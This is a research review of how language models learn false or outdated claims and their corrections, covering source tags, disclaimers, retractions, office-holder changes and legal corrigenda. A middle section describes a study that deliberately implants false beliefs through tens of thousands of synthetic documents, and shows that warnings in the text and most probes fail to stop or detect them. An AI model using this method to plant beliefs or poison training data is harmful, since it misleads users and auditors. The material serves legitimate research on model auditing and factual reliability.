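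One possible explanation involves gradients, the directions in which each text pushes a model's weights. After the first stage, a definition with the reliable tag pushed the weights in a direction closer to the one that would improve answers to questions about that alias. The researchers measured this difference but couldn't say what caused it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect as a kind of inference in which the reliability of a source is a hypothesis that explains the rest of the training data.

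A model can also learn false claims because they come from a usually reliable source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a version of the experiment in which the tags correctly marked definitions as true or false only 95% of the time. The model then relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers, so it learned false definitions with the trusted tag more readily than true ones with the distrusted tag. If the same happens with real text, a model could more readily learn a retracted paper's claims because the journal that published it has a good record.

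This result may not apply to real training. The data were artificial, and in one test the model learned definitions with a new tag better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers couldn't explain. The effect also depended on the batch size, the number of texts a model processes before each update to its weights. It weakened as batches grew and practically vanished when a batch held the whole dataset. Lee and colleagues likewise found that paraphrases helped only with smaller batches. Developers usually pretrain large models with large batches, so both effects may be weaker in those models.

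The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, can also matter. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a label stating a false fact preceded each training document about that fact. At the lowest of three learning rates, the model treated the fact as true only when the label was present, but at the two higher rates it did so with or without the label.

A clue to a text's reliability also has to come before the claim, because a source named in the last line can't affect a model's prediction of the lines above. When Li and colleagues moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups of newspapers. News sites often print corrections at the foot of an article, too late for the model to use them when predicting the claim.

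### What the model already believes

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested how well a model's existing knowledge resists contradiction in continued training. They further trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on texts about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. The texts ranged from social media posts to academic prose, and a fixed share of them contained a plausible but false version of the fact.

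| False share of the new text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Typically, another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. With equal numbers of true and false texts, no more than a third of answers matched the false version, which suggests that the model's earlier knowledge gave the true version an advantage. But common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although one might expect the opposite. Individual answers also tended to stay stable for long periods and then change suddenly.

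When a developer updates a model with corrections, the roles are reversed because the model has already learned the stale association and the correction is the new version. If the same pattern holds, many stale associations would remain after training on new text in which the two versions are equally common. The correction would have to be much more common than the stale version in the new text, although the order of the training texts could also affect the outcome.

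A model can come to favour a false claim over even a very familiar fact if the claim is repeated often enough in training. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements naming the wrong capital, with 1,000 statements per country. The models then favoured the wrong capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons.

Tian and Rizoiu next compared two ways of undoing the damage. In the first, they trained affected models on more text that didn't mention the countries, and the wrong city came up more often, in 146 of 165 answers instead of 121. In the second, they trained models on the true statements, and the models again favoured the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. An outdated claim will therefore probably persist in a model even if its developer stops adding it to the training data.

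Later training on true statements didn't always fully repair the effects of false ones. The researchers had the models play a game in which their answers to seven yes-or-no questions pick out a country's capital from eight cities. Models that had learned false capitals in place of the true ones, and then received the correction, chose the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same corrective training. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually do on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

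### How originals and corrections compare

We can use these findings to estimate whether a model is more likely to learn an error or its official correction when a corpus contains both. This estimate is an inference, because most of the experiments used invented facts and none used real errata or retraction notices.

| Influence | Side it usually favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Original | Other sites copy it and later articles repeat it, while the correction is often a single notice |
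| Variety of wording | Original | News stories, blogs and later papers retell it, while notices tend to use set phrases |
| Style | Correction, if the original is a rumour; neither, if it is a journal article or a law | Models favour formal text over informal text, but not one formal style over another |
| Agreement with the corpus | Original at first | The correction gains only when other writers adopt it |
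| Existing belief | Original in continued training; neither in training from scratch | A model that is being updated has usually learned the original already |

The strongest evidence concerns frequency, and the original claim is often far more common than its correction. For errors in Internet standards, for instance, Gracia found almost no pages with the corrected wording. A formal style can't make up for a difference that large, since models favored the more formal version in only about 60% of comparisons when both versions were equally common. Often style doesn't help the correction at all. A retraction notice is no more formal than the paper it retracts, and models in Li and colleagues' test favored newspapers and scientific reports equally.

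Hsiao and Schneider found that later biomedical papers rarely acknowledge a retraction, so a model that learns to favor sources that agree with the majority could give little weight to retraction notices. The notices also have to mention the claim they withdraw, and *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that explicit warnings that a document is false weakened a model's belief only in the most implausible claims.

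A change of prime minister is news, so journalists, encyclopedia editors and government websites all give the new name within days, in formal prose and in many different wordings. New text then agrees on the new name, and only existing pages and, in continued training, what the model learned earlier still support the old one. A corrected figure in a technical standard isn't news, so it gets no such coverage.

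Many corrections change only part of a claim, and a model can learn the parts separately. Tian and Rizoiu showed this with Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained models on passages that combined either number with either wording, and collected 12 answers for each combination.

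When the passages said "arrests for arson", 8 of 12 answers repeated the arrest story if the number was 183, and 7 of 12 did if it was 24. When the passages referred to charges, no answer mentioned arrests, even if the number was wrong. This small test covers a single story, but it shows how a correction could fail even when a model learns it. An erratum that only replaced 183 with 24 would have produced models that gave the right number of people but still said police had arrested them for arson.

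## Does marking a claim as false stop a model from learning it?

A correction usually has to repeat the claim it corrects. A retraction notice gives the title of the withdrawn paper, which often states the finding, and a fact-check normally opens with the rumour. Training on these texts therefore makes a model more likely to produce the words of the old claim. A warning before the claim could limit this effect, because the model could learn to expect the claim only after a warning.

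Even the word "not" may only partly stop a model from learning a false claim. In a side experiment to their work on source tags, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on statements that an alias "is" or "is not" a certain famous person. The "is" statements influenced the model's answers more than the "is not" statements when the researchers asked who the alias was, but not when they asked about the person's life, such as which country they had lived in. The researchers mention this only in a footnote, without figures.

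### Teaching a model one false claim

The most thorough evidence on warnings comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues deliberately taught language models false claims. AI safety researchers sometimes want a model to accept a false claim, for example to test methods for auditing models, and they need to know whether the model has really accepted it.

For each claim, the team started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. A language model then listed types of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, generated ideas for specific documents of each type, and wrote and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for roughly $80. The team added 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model from Meta, on the mixture. They did this for 24 claims at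 four levels of plausibility, usually training a separate model for each claim.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
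| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic physics |

Outdated claims probably belong in the more plausible grades, because most were once correct, or at least convincing enough for a journal or newspaper to print.

### How deep the belief went

A model can repeat a claim without using it elsewhere, so the researchers tested belief in three ways. To test generality, they gave the models tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. For example, a model that had learned cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. The models used most of the false claims in such tasks, though less often when the claim was egregious.

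To test robustness, the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another AI model argue against them for four turns. Most beliefs survived, though the egregious ones again held up least well. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text about it. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, switched from one version of the claim to the other partway through in 10% of cases or fewer.

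For comparison, the researchers also put each claim in the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. This also affected the models' work on indirect tasks, but the models often abandoned the claim when challenged.

In the third test, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the newly learned falsehoods as true. A stricter version, trained on a smaller model that had learned 20 false and 20 true claims, identified most of the false ones, but it missed every claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

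These tests don't always give the same result, as the gravity example shows, so "belief" is a loose term. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs that a researcher can check directly.

### How much text it took

The researchers compared training sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. More documents continued to increase belief in egregious claims, and belief as measured by the hardest test, in which a model read the full true and false accounts and judged which was more likely.

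For plausible claims, a smaller set of documents repeated several times worked about as well as a large set, but egregious claims needed more variety. With the same amount of training, belief in one egregious claim was 80% with 40,000 different documents and 50% with 2,000.

The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before this training. The logarithm of that probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

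This makes old claims harder to correct, at least when a developer updates an existing model. A model that has learned an outdated claim will already assign it a relatively high probability, so more text repeating the claim, for whatever reason, should easily reinforce it.

### What the warnings did

The researchers then added warnings to the training documents and tested the models without the warnings. They also tried conversations between a user and an assistant in place of documents.

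| Addition to the training text | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| A sentence saying that the document is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Weaker for egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
| A statement that this is "a fake document from Makebelievistan" | The same |
| A longer preamble that summarises the false story and points out which parts are false | The same |
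| A warning in each conversation, in either the user's question or the assistant's answer | The same, with a slightly larger effect in the question |
| An instruction to pretend that the story is true, at the top of each document | No belief in egregious claims, and less belief in the others on the hardest test |
| An instruction to pretend that the story is true, before each conversation | No belief in claims of any grade |

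When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the disclaimer and classified the content as false. The experiment can't show whether the models didn't use this ability during training or did identify the claim as false and learned it anyway.

Other results also suggest that recognising a document as unreliable has little effect on learning from it. Before training, Llama rated many of the documents without warnings as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as those with a warning, but it still learned from them. After training, it rated documents about the false claim it was trained on as more realistic than it had before, and for some plausible claims it rated them as more realistic than genuine web pages. The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about this method before teaching it the false claims, and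 it learned the claims just as well.

For plausible claims, the only method that worked was the instruction to pretend, and it worked only in conversations. The researchers suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. Summarising the false story in advance can't be the whole explanation, because the longer preamble also did that and failed. But the successful version differed from that preamble in both format and instruction, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

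The nearest equivalent on the web is a retracted paper with a "Retracted" label at the top. The rest of the paper still argues for its finding, as the synthetic documents did. If real training works the same way, labelling retracted papers helps human readers but does little to stop a model from learning their claims.

A good news report about a retraction mentions the old claim once or twice and devotes the rest to what went wrong and what researchers now think. Slocum and colleagues didn't test text of this kind. The closest evidence comes from Tian and Rizoiu, who trained a small model on the false Facebook posts about bushfire arson, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text.

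Replacing the false wording largely kept the models from learning the false story, but they didn't learn the correct number of people charged with lighting fires. They gave a wrong number in 18 of 36 answers after training on the corrected posts, compared with 17 after the false posts and 2 after neutral text.

### Why credible sources made little difference

Slocum and colleagues also varied how trustworthy the documents appeared. One version replaced all fictional people and institutions with well-known real ones, another used believable invented ones, and a third removed every name and sign of authority. Training on each version instilled the false claims equally strongly. This seems to contradict the earlier experiments in which models gave more weight to newspapers than to novels and learned more from sources that had proved reliable.

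Both results could be right, because the experiments created different kinds of conflict. Li and colleagues gave a model equal numbers of texts on each side, so a slight preference could decide the outcome. In *Believe It or Not*, all 40,000 documents supported the same claim, and the only opposition came from what the model had learned before. Suppose a credible source multiplies the odds in favour of its version by 1.5. If the two versions are equally common, this raises the probability of the credible one from 50% to 60%, roughly the size of the preference for newspapers. If 99% of the text gives the credible version, the same advantage raises its probability only to 99.3%, a change too small for most tests to detect.

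The experiments also changed different features of the text. Li and colleagues compared whole writing styles, while Slocum and colleagues mostly changed only names. When Slocum and colleagues replaced technical language with everyday wording, belief fell somewhat on some tests, which fits the earlier preference for formal text. They note that this change also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

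A model may also need training on which sources are reliable before a source's name affects what it learns. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model got that training in its first stage, but the synthetic documents gave Llama no evidence that a claim from a famous university was more likely to be right than one from an invented institute. Llama could have learned this in pretraining, but if so, the effect was too weak to detect.

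Studies also disagree about whether models take a source's credibility into account when a claim appears in the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models follow false claims more often when the source looks more credible. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 13 models were close to chance at giving reliable websites more weight than unreliable ones, and that their answers depended about twice as much on a site's popularity as on its reliability.

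### Fine-tuning on one claim is not pretraining

The main objection to all these results is that nobody trains a commercial model this way. Cloud and Slocum (2025) raise this objection themselves in *Narrow finetuning is different*. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, and it is narrow when the new text covers a single subject. Such text does not constrain most of the model's behaviour, so it can cause odd side effects that broader training would have prevented. It can also make the subject far too prominent in the model, and what the model learns may be more fragile than ordinary knowledge.

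One model that had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brought up the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Traces of the false claims also appeared in the models' activations on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, warn that such models may not be realistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

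Slocum and colleagues added the ordinary web documents to reduce this problem. They also began every synthetic document with the same tag, which taught the model to raise the subject mainly after that tag. Both measures made the claims less prominent, but the models still treated them as true, so an unnatural focus on the subject can't explain the whole result.

The proportions remain very different from those in pretraining. Half of the documents in these experiments concerned one claim, while the same 20 million tokens would be about one token in 300,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining text, spread among pages that contradict the claim. Nobody has shown that 2,000 to 10,000 documents would be enough in pretraining, and many official corrections concern errors with far fewer copies. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment is a little closer to real conditions because false posts made up only 1.76%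 of its training tokens, but it still involved continued training of a small model on one story.

The warnings were also unrealistic because every document about a claim had one. On the web, only some pages about a claim have warnings, and those pages disagree more often with the rest of the corpus. A model could learn from this pattern to discount text that follows a warning, as models learned to discount unreliable tags. However, Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of web text that presumably included many warnings, and it still learned plausible claims from documents marked as false.

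Because of this objection, the results can't be used to estimate how often real corrections fail, but they still support a narrower conclusion. A model can recognise a warning and still learn the claim that follows it, so developers can't assume that a label in the training text is enough. This applies most directly when they continue training an existing model on a small, focused collection of text. Cloud and Slocum point out that post-training is also much narrower than pretraining. More capable models might use warnings better, but the general trend with size gives little reason to expect it. Larger models learned the false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, and GPT-4.1 was among those that learned them most strongly, though the researchers didn't report repeating the disclaimer tests on it.

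### Do models know which articles journals have retracted?

If models learned from retraction notices, they should at least be able to identify the best-known retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this on three models with 161 retracted articles that had attracted unusual attention on social media. All were retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' estimated training cutoffs. Thelwall gave the models, which had no web access, the title and abstract of each article and asked whether the article had been retracted.

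| Model | Recognised as retracted | Called not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) | 88% |

Chance does not explain the correct answers. When Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted, the models wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times in about 48,800 usable answers. All three models also identified the same 14 retracted articles, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their answers were independent.

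But the models' explanations of the retractions were usually vague and at least partly wrong. Gemma 3 correctly reported that a famous paper on superconductivity had been retracted, but gave fabricated data as the reason. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

The test can't show whether the 82% to 88% arose because these models trained on the papers but not the retraction notices, or because they trained on the notices too but didn't learn from them. Either would produce the same answers. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have not published the training data for these models, so nobody can look up which notices were in it. Both explanations are plausible, since the open corpus that Gracia searched contained a mention of the retraction for only a minority of the sampled papers.

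The wording of the question could also have kept the models from using some of what they had learned. They often replied that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, which suggests that they searched the text in the prompt instead of recalling anything. Thelwall adds that a model may have learned about a retraction without connecting it to the paper's title or abstract, for instance from newspaper reports that a scientist's superconductivity claims had been discredited.

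Thelwall also did not test whether the models would state the papers' findings as true. A model could reject the link between the MMR vaccine and autism without identifying Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet* as retracted, or it could identify the retraction and still repeat a finding from the paper in another answer. To connect the answers to the training text, a researcher would need a model with a public corpus, such as Olmo 3. The researcher could then compare the model's answers with how many copies of each paper and of its retraction notice the corpus contains.

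## Does the model hold the newer version but prefer the older one?

A model that gives an outdated answer may never have learned the newer version, or it may have learned both and still favour the older one. Both failures can produce the same answer, so Thelwall's questions about retracted articles couldn't show which had occurred. A model might also have learned both versions without learning when each applied. Adding a date to the question helps to distinguish these possibilities.

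| What the model has learned | Likely answer to a plain question | Likely answer if the question gives a date after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Only the older version | Older | Older, or a guess |
| Both, each linked to its period | Often the older | Newer |
| Both, with no link to a period | Either, depending on how common each is | Much the same as without a date |

Models often fail to recall facts they have stored, even when the facts never change. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 unchanging facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% unless they reasoned before answering.

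A model can also retain a trace of a fact after it stops giving that fact in its answers. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, researchers taught a model one fact after another by repeating single sentences. Some facts stopped appearing in any of its answers, but their sentences kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training.

### Changes of office-holder

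Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for stored but losing facts among people who had taken over a post from someone else. They define a parametric temporal conflict by two conditions:

*P*(*a*_old | *q*) > *P*(*a*_new | *q*)

*P*(*a*_new | *q*, *c*) ≫ *P*(*a*_old | *q*, *c*)

Here *q* is a question such as "Who is the CEO of Deutsche Telekom?", *a*_old and *a*_new are the earlier and later holders of the post, and *c* is a cue such as "As of 2015". The model favours the earlier name until the question mentions a date in the later holder's term. "Parametric" means that both names come from the model's weights, not the prompt. The second condition requires a large difference, but the researchers counted any lead for the newer name as meeting it.

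They took 8,746 changes in who held a post, all dated between 2010 and 2024, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The posts were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. They compared the average log-probability per token that four open base models gave to the names of the old and new holders.

To exclude changes the model didn't know about, they kept a change only if the newer name had an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a probability of about 5%) when the question included the date. The filter is fairly lenient, since a two-token name passes if its first token has a probability of 1% and its second 25%.

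| Model | Changes that passed the filter | Conflicts among these | Conflicts in which a date prefix made the newer name win | Conflicts in which activation patching did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 61% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 7.1% | 78% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 8.5% | 79% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 10.3% | 81% | 82% |

Conflicts account for only a small part of the models' outdated preferences. All four models favoured the older name for 53% to 54% of the changes when the question gave no date. In Llama, adding the date put the newer name ahead in only about one in seven of those cases. In the rest, the model could have lacked the newer name or not linked the names to a date.

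Some of the conflicts may also be noise. The published rates imply that the date moved the smallest model from the older name to the newer one for 2.4% of all changes, and from the newer to the older for about 1.9%. The difference is clearer in Llama, at 7.3% against 2.8%.

The date prefix in the table was a short phrase such as "In 2015:" before the question. It succeeded partly because the researchers had selected cases in which a similar cue worked, but the result does show that the effect persists when the wording changes. Asking for "the current, most up-to-date fact" worked in only 15% to 42% of conflicts, which suggests that the models could link a name to a year but did not reliably treat the latest name as current. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* provides similar evidence. When researchers asked OLMo 2 models about 18 facts that change regularly, some answers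 were current and others were years out of date.

These figures come from comparing two supplied names. When the base models wrote their own answers, they named the newer holder in only 1% to 15% of conflicts, even with the date prefix. Often they named nobody, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Since these are base models and not assistants, they may have failed to answer the question rather than lacked the knowledge.

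### Swapping activations between two questions

The last column of the table comes from activation patching, a way to test which part of a computation affects an answer. A language model passes its text through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these models. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer takes those numbers as input.

Hossain and colleagues first ran a model on the dated question and saved the last token's activations at one layer. They then ran it on the undated question, replaced the activations at the same point with the saved ones, and ran the remaining layers. If the newer name now ranked above the older one, the saved activations were enough to change the preference.

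At the most effective layer, this happened in 72% to 85% of conflicts. Replacements in roughly the first 60% of the layers had almost no effect. The result supports the claim that the model stores the newer name, because its weights stayed the same and the newer name was not in the prompt. It is weaker evidence of where the model stores the two names, since the last token's activations in the late layers largely determine the next token anyway.

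The researchers also calculated the average difference between dated and undated activations and added it to undated runs. This made the newer name win in 29% to 62% of conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% for a random change of the same size. Even the random change often worked, so the two names were probably nearly tied in many conflicts.

For all these tests, the researchers identified conflicts using both names and the date of the change, which they already knew. They also tried to detect conflicts automatically by training a probe on the activations from undated questions. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random conflict above a random non-conflict, was 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the main threshold, the probe detected only 3% to 23% of the conflicts.

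A list of conflicts from one model would not help much with another, either. Of the 1,287 changes that produced a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four.

### How two stored versions compete

Hossain and colleagues had to infer that a model had learned both names, but Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) taught models both versions directly in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. They further trained four small models on all the biographies, and a second copy of each model without the contradictory ones.

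The researchers then converted each layer's activations into a provisional prediction, as if that layer were the last. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' predictions grew more certain through the middle layers. From about layer 40, predictions kept growing more certain in the copy trained on one version but became less certain in the copy trained on two, as probability moved to competing answers. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

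Next, they took the output of one attention layer in the copy without contradictions and patched it into the copy with them. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. At the layer where this worked best, it switched the answer to the other version in 21% to 67% of cases. They repeated the experiment with real subjects from the DYNAMICQA dataset, pairing each fact with an altered version, and the rate fell to 14% to 43%. These subjects were also in the models' pretraining data, where the researchers couldn't control how often each answer appeared.

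Attention layers have many heads that work in parallel. For each conflict, Pham and colleagues found the 30 heads that contributed most to the losing version and amplified their output. The losing version then won in 84% to 99% of the invented cases and 48% to 78% of the real ones. A model can therefore retain a version it doesn't give, although the researchers had to know that version to choose the heads.

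They found no single set of heads that settled conflicts across cases. When they patched only the heads that were important in at least half of the conflicts, the answer changed in 5% to 52% of invented cases and 3% to 29% of real ones. They suggest that each version has its own route to the output and that the stronger signal determines the answer. This would fit ordinary pretraining, which never compares the two versions. A more thorough search could still find a shared mechanism. The intervention experiments also covered only attention heads, although earlier work has linked other parts of the layers to factual recall.

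This experiment can't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary models, because the researchers created them through repeated training on invented or altered text.

### Vietnam's new map

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed the correct answers to thousands of questions. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) used the reform to test 67 models, including many commercial assistants. Unlike Hossain and colleagues, they scored the models' written answers. A typical question gives a commune's old address and asks which province it is in. For example, Hòa Hiệp commune was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province and is now in Ho Chi Minh City.

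The researchers counted a model as knowing the reform if, when the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation, it gave the new province for at least half of the places in merged provinces. At least 20 models passed. Of the 26 models they ran on their own machines, only one passed, and the other 25 gave the new province in at most 5% of answers however the question was worded. The simplest explanation is that those 25 models lack knowledge of the reform.

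Most of the 20 models that knew the reform did not use it by default. Asked a plain question, 14 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of answers. When the question began with "As of" and a recent month, six of the 20 gave it alone every time. The date had less effect on others, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which reached only 20%, and Claude Opus 4.8, which reached only 14%, mostly because it named both provinces.

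Including a date in the question is a better test than mentioning the reform, because mentioning it can help a model guess. MiniMax-M3 had not shown that it knew the reform, but it went from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned the reform. With only a date, it and two similar models stayed between 1% and 8%. Guessing may still explain part of the improvement in Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, which had shown that they knew the reform, because the date also made them assign places in unchanged provinces to a neighbouring province.

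Someone who uses an old address might reasonably want the old province in the answer. Removing the old province from the questions made little difference, but the questions still named a district that no longer existed. Phan and Nguyen also asked about places by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers, so the old address explains much of their earlier behaviour. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

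Giving the models today's date was often not enough to correct their answers. The researchers put the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. When the models could reason and the date was in the question itself, seven of eight never gave the old province alone.

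These results are the clearest evidence that recent assistants can hold a newer version and still give the older one. They cover one reform in one language, and Phan and Nguyen did not examine the models' training data, so they can't say why the models still give the old map. The question format also matters. Phan and Nguyen note that the models tested in *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write the answer themselves.

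### Corrected errors in EU law

An official correction differs from a reform because the original text was never right. Gracia found that training datasets often contain such originals, and also tested five chat models, from Mistral 7B to Qwen3 235B, with 59 questions on serious errors in EU acts. The models answered without access to any documents. The correct answer to each question under the originally published text differed from the one under the corrected text.

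In 57% of the 295 answers, the models gave neither version, and a model said it didn't know in only one answer. Of the 127 answers that gave a version, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous one. The margin of error is wide, from 31% to 60%, because the models answered the same few questions, and it includes the 50% we would expect from guessing between the two versions.

The result is therefore weak evidence that the models had stored the errors. On three questions all five models gave the erroneous version, so they were not all guessing at random. For example, all five answered that a certain test for plastics in contact with food was not mandatory, which matches the published text but not the corrected one. They could have learned this from similar training text, or the published version may be the more natural guess. Questions about passages that had never needed correction would have helped to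 tell these explanations apart, but Gracia included none.

Gracia then showed the same models both passages and asked which one was correct and applied. Each pair appeared in both orders.

| Information given with the two passages | Corrected passage chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Name of the act and location of the passage | 53% |
| The same, plus dates and the labels "original text" and "corrigendum" | 93% overall; 99–100% for the four larger models and 65% for Mistral 7B |

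Without labels, the order of the passages mattered much more than their content. The four larger models chose the second passage in 82% to 95% of cases, and they chose the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. A model that always chose the second passage would score 50%, whatever it had learned. The 53% score shows that the models couldn't reliably tell which version applied, but it gives almost no information about what they had stored. Gracia also points out that the test can't distinguish models that had seen neither version from models that had seen both but had no way to tell them apart.

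A person who knew nothing about EU law could have used the labels to pick the corrigendum. The larger models' scores of 99% to 100% therefore show that they can use a label in a prompt, but not that they had learned the correction or that the same label would work in training text.

Even telling a model in the prompt which version is newer doesn't always help. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when the prompt contained the newest statement and an unrelated one. When an obsolete statement replaced the unrelated one, Qwen2.5 answered only 33 correctly, although the prompt gave the order of events. Qwen3's accuracy fell only to 88%. In at least one question, the newer statement was invented and the obsolete one was true, so the model's training may have supported the obsolete answer.

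Including a date in the question also helps less with corrected errors than with changes of office-holder. Boris Johnson was prime minister in 2020, so pages from that year correctly link his name to the date. But a faulty provision and its correction belong to the same act, so a page that quotes either one may give the same act number and year. As with retracted papers, a more direct test would need a model with a public training corpus, and would compare the probabilities of the two wordings with and without a mention of the corrigendum.

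Without such a test, missing knowledge is the simpler explanation for most of the answers about EU law. The models usually gave neither version, and Gracia found no corrigenda in the part of the legal dataset checked for them.

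## Does newer data, or training in date order, make the newer version win?

After a country changes its prime minister, nearly all new pages on the subject name the new one. Adding those pages to the corpus lowers the old name's share of the text, and repeating them or training on them last can further weaken the old name's influence on the model. Even so, models often give answers several years older than their newest data.

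### How web text changes over time

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured change in three training corpora built from Common Crawl, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They grouped pages by crawl year and compared each year with 2013. The mix of topics, the mix of parts of speech and the average meaning of the documents all moved further from their 2013 values almost every year. Some of this change came from the crawler rather than the web. In 2017, for instance, Common Crawl widened its coverage, and the number of sites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two.

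To see how this affects models, they trained a separate model with 411 million weights on each year of each corpus and tested it on the other years. They reported the excess loss,

Δ*L*(*s*, *t*) = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*),

where *L*(*s*, *t*) is the loss on text from year *t* of a model trained on year *s*. Subtracting *L*(*t*, *t*) allows for the fact that some years' text is harder to predict. The excess loss grew steadily with the distance between the two years, and it grew faster when the test year came after the training year. A model trained on 2015 pages would therefore typically do worse on 2020 pages than a model trained on 2020 pages would do on those from 2015.

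One likely reason is that a crawl from 2020 includes many older pages, as well as newer pages that discuss past events, while no page from 2015 describes 2020. The old pages that help a newer model predict old text can also teach it outdated claims. These losses reflect how well a model predicts everything on a page, including style and formatting, so they can't show which version of a claim it would give.

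Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found a similar asymmetry in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained four models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 respectively. They then fine-tuned each model on news, Twitter and science tasks from different years and tested it on every year. The models did best when the pretraining data and the test came from about the same time, and performance fell more steeply when the test was newer than the pretraining data than when it was older.

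Fine-tuning on text from the test year did not remove this disadvantage. However, each year between the fine-tuning data and the test reduced performance about seven times as much as each year between the pretraining data and the test. In a much smaller model, with 20 million weights, the age of the pretraining data had almost no effect.

### The gap between the newest data and the effective cutoff

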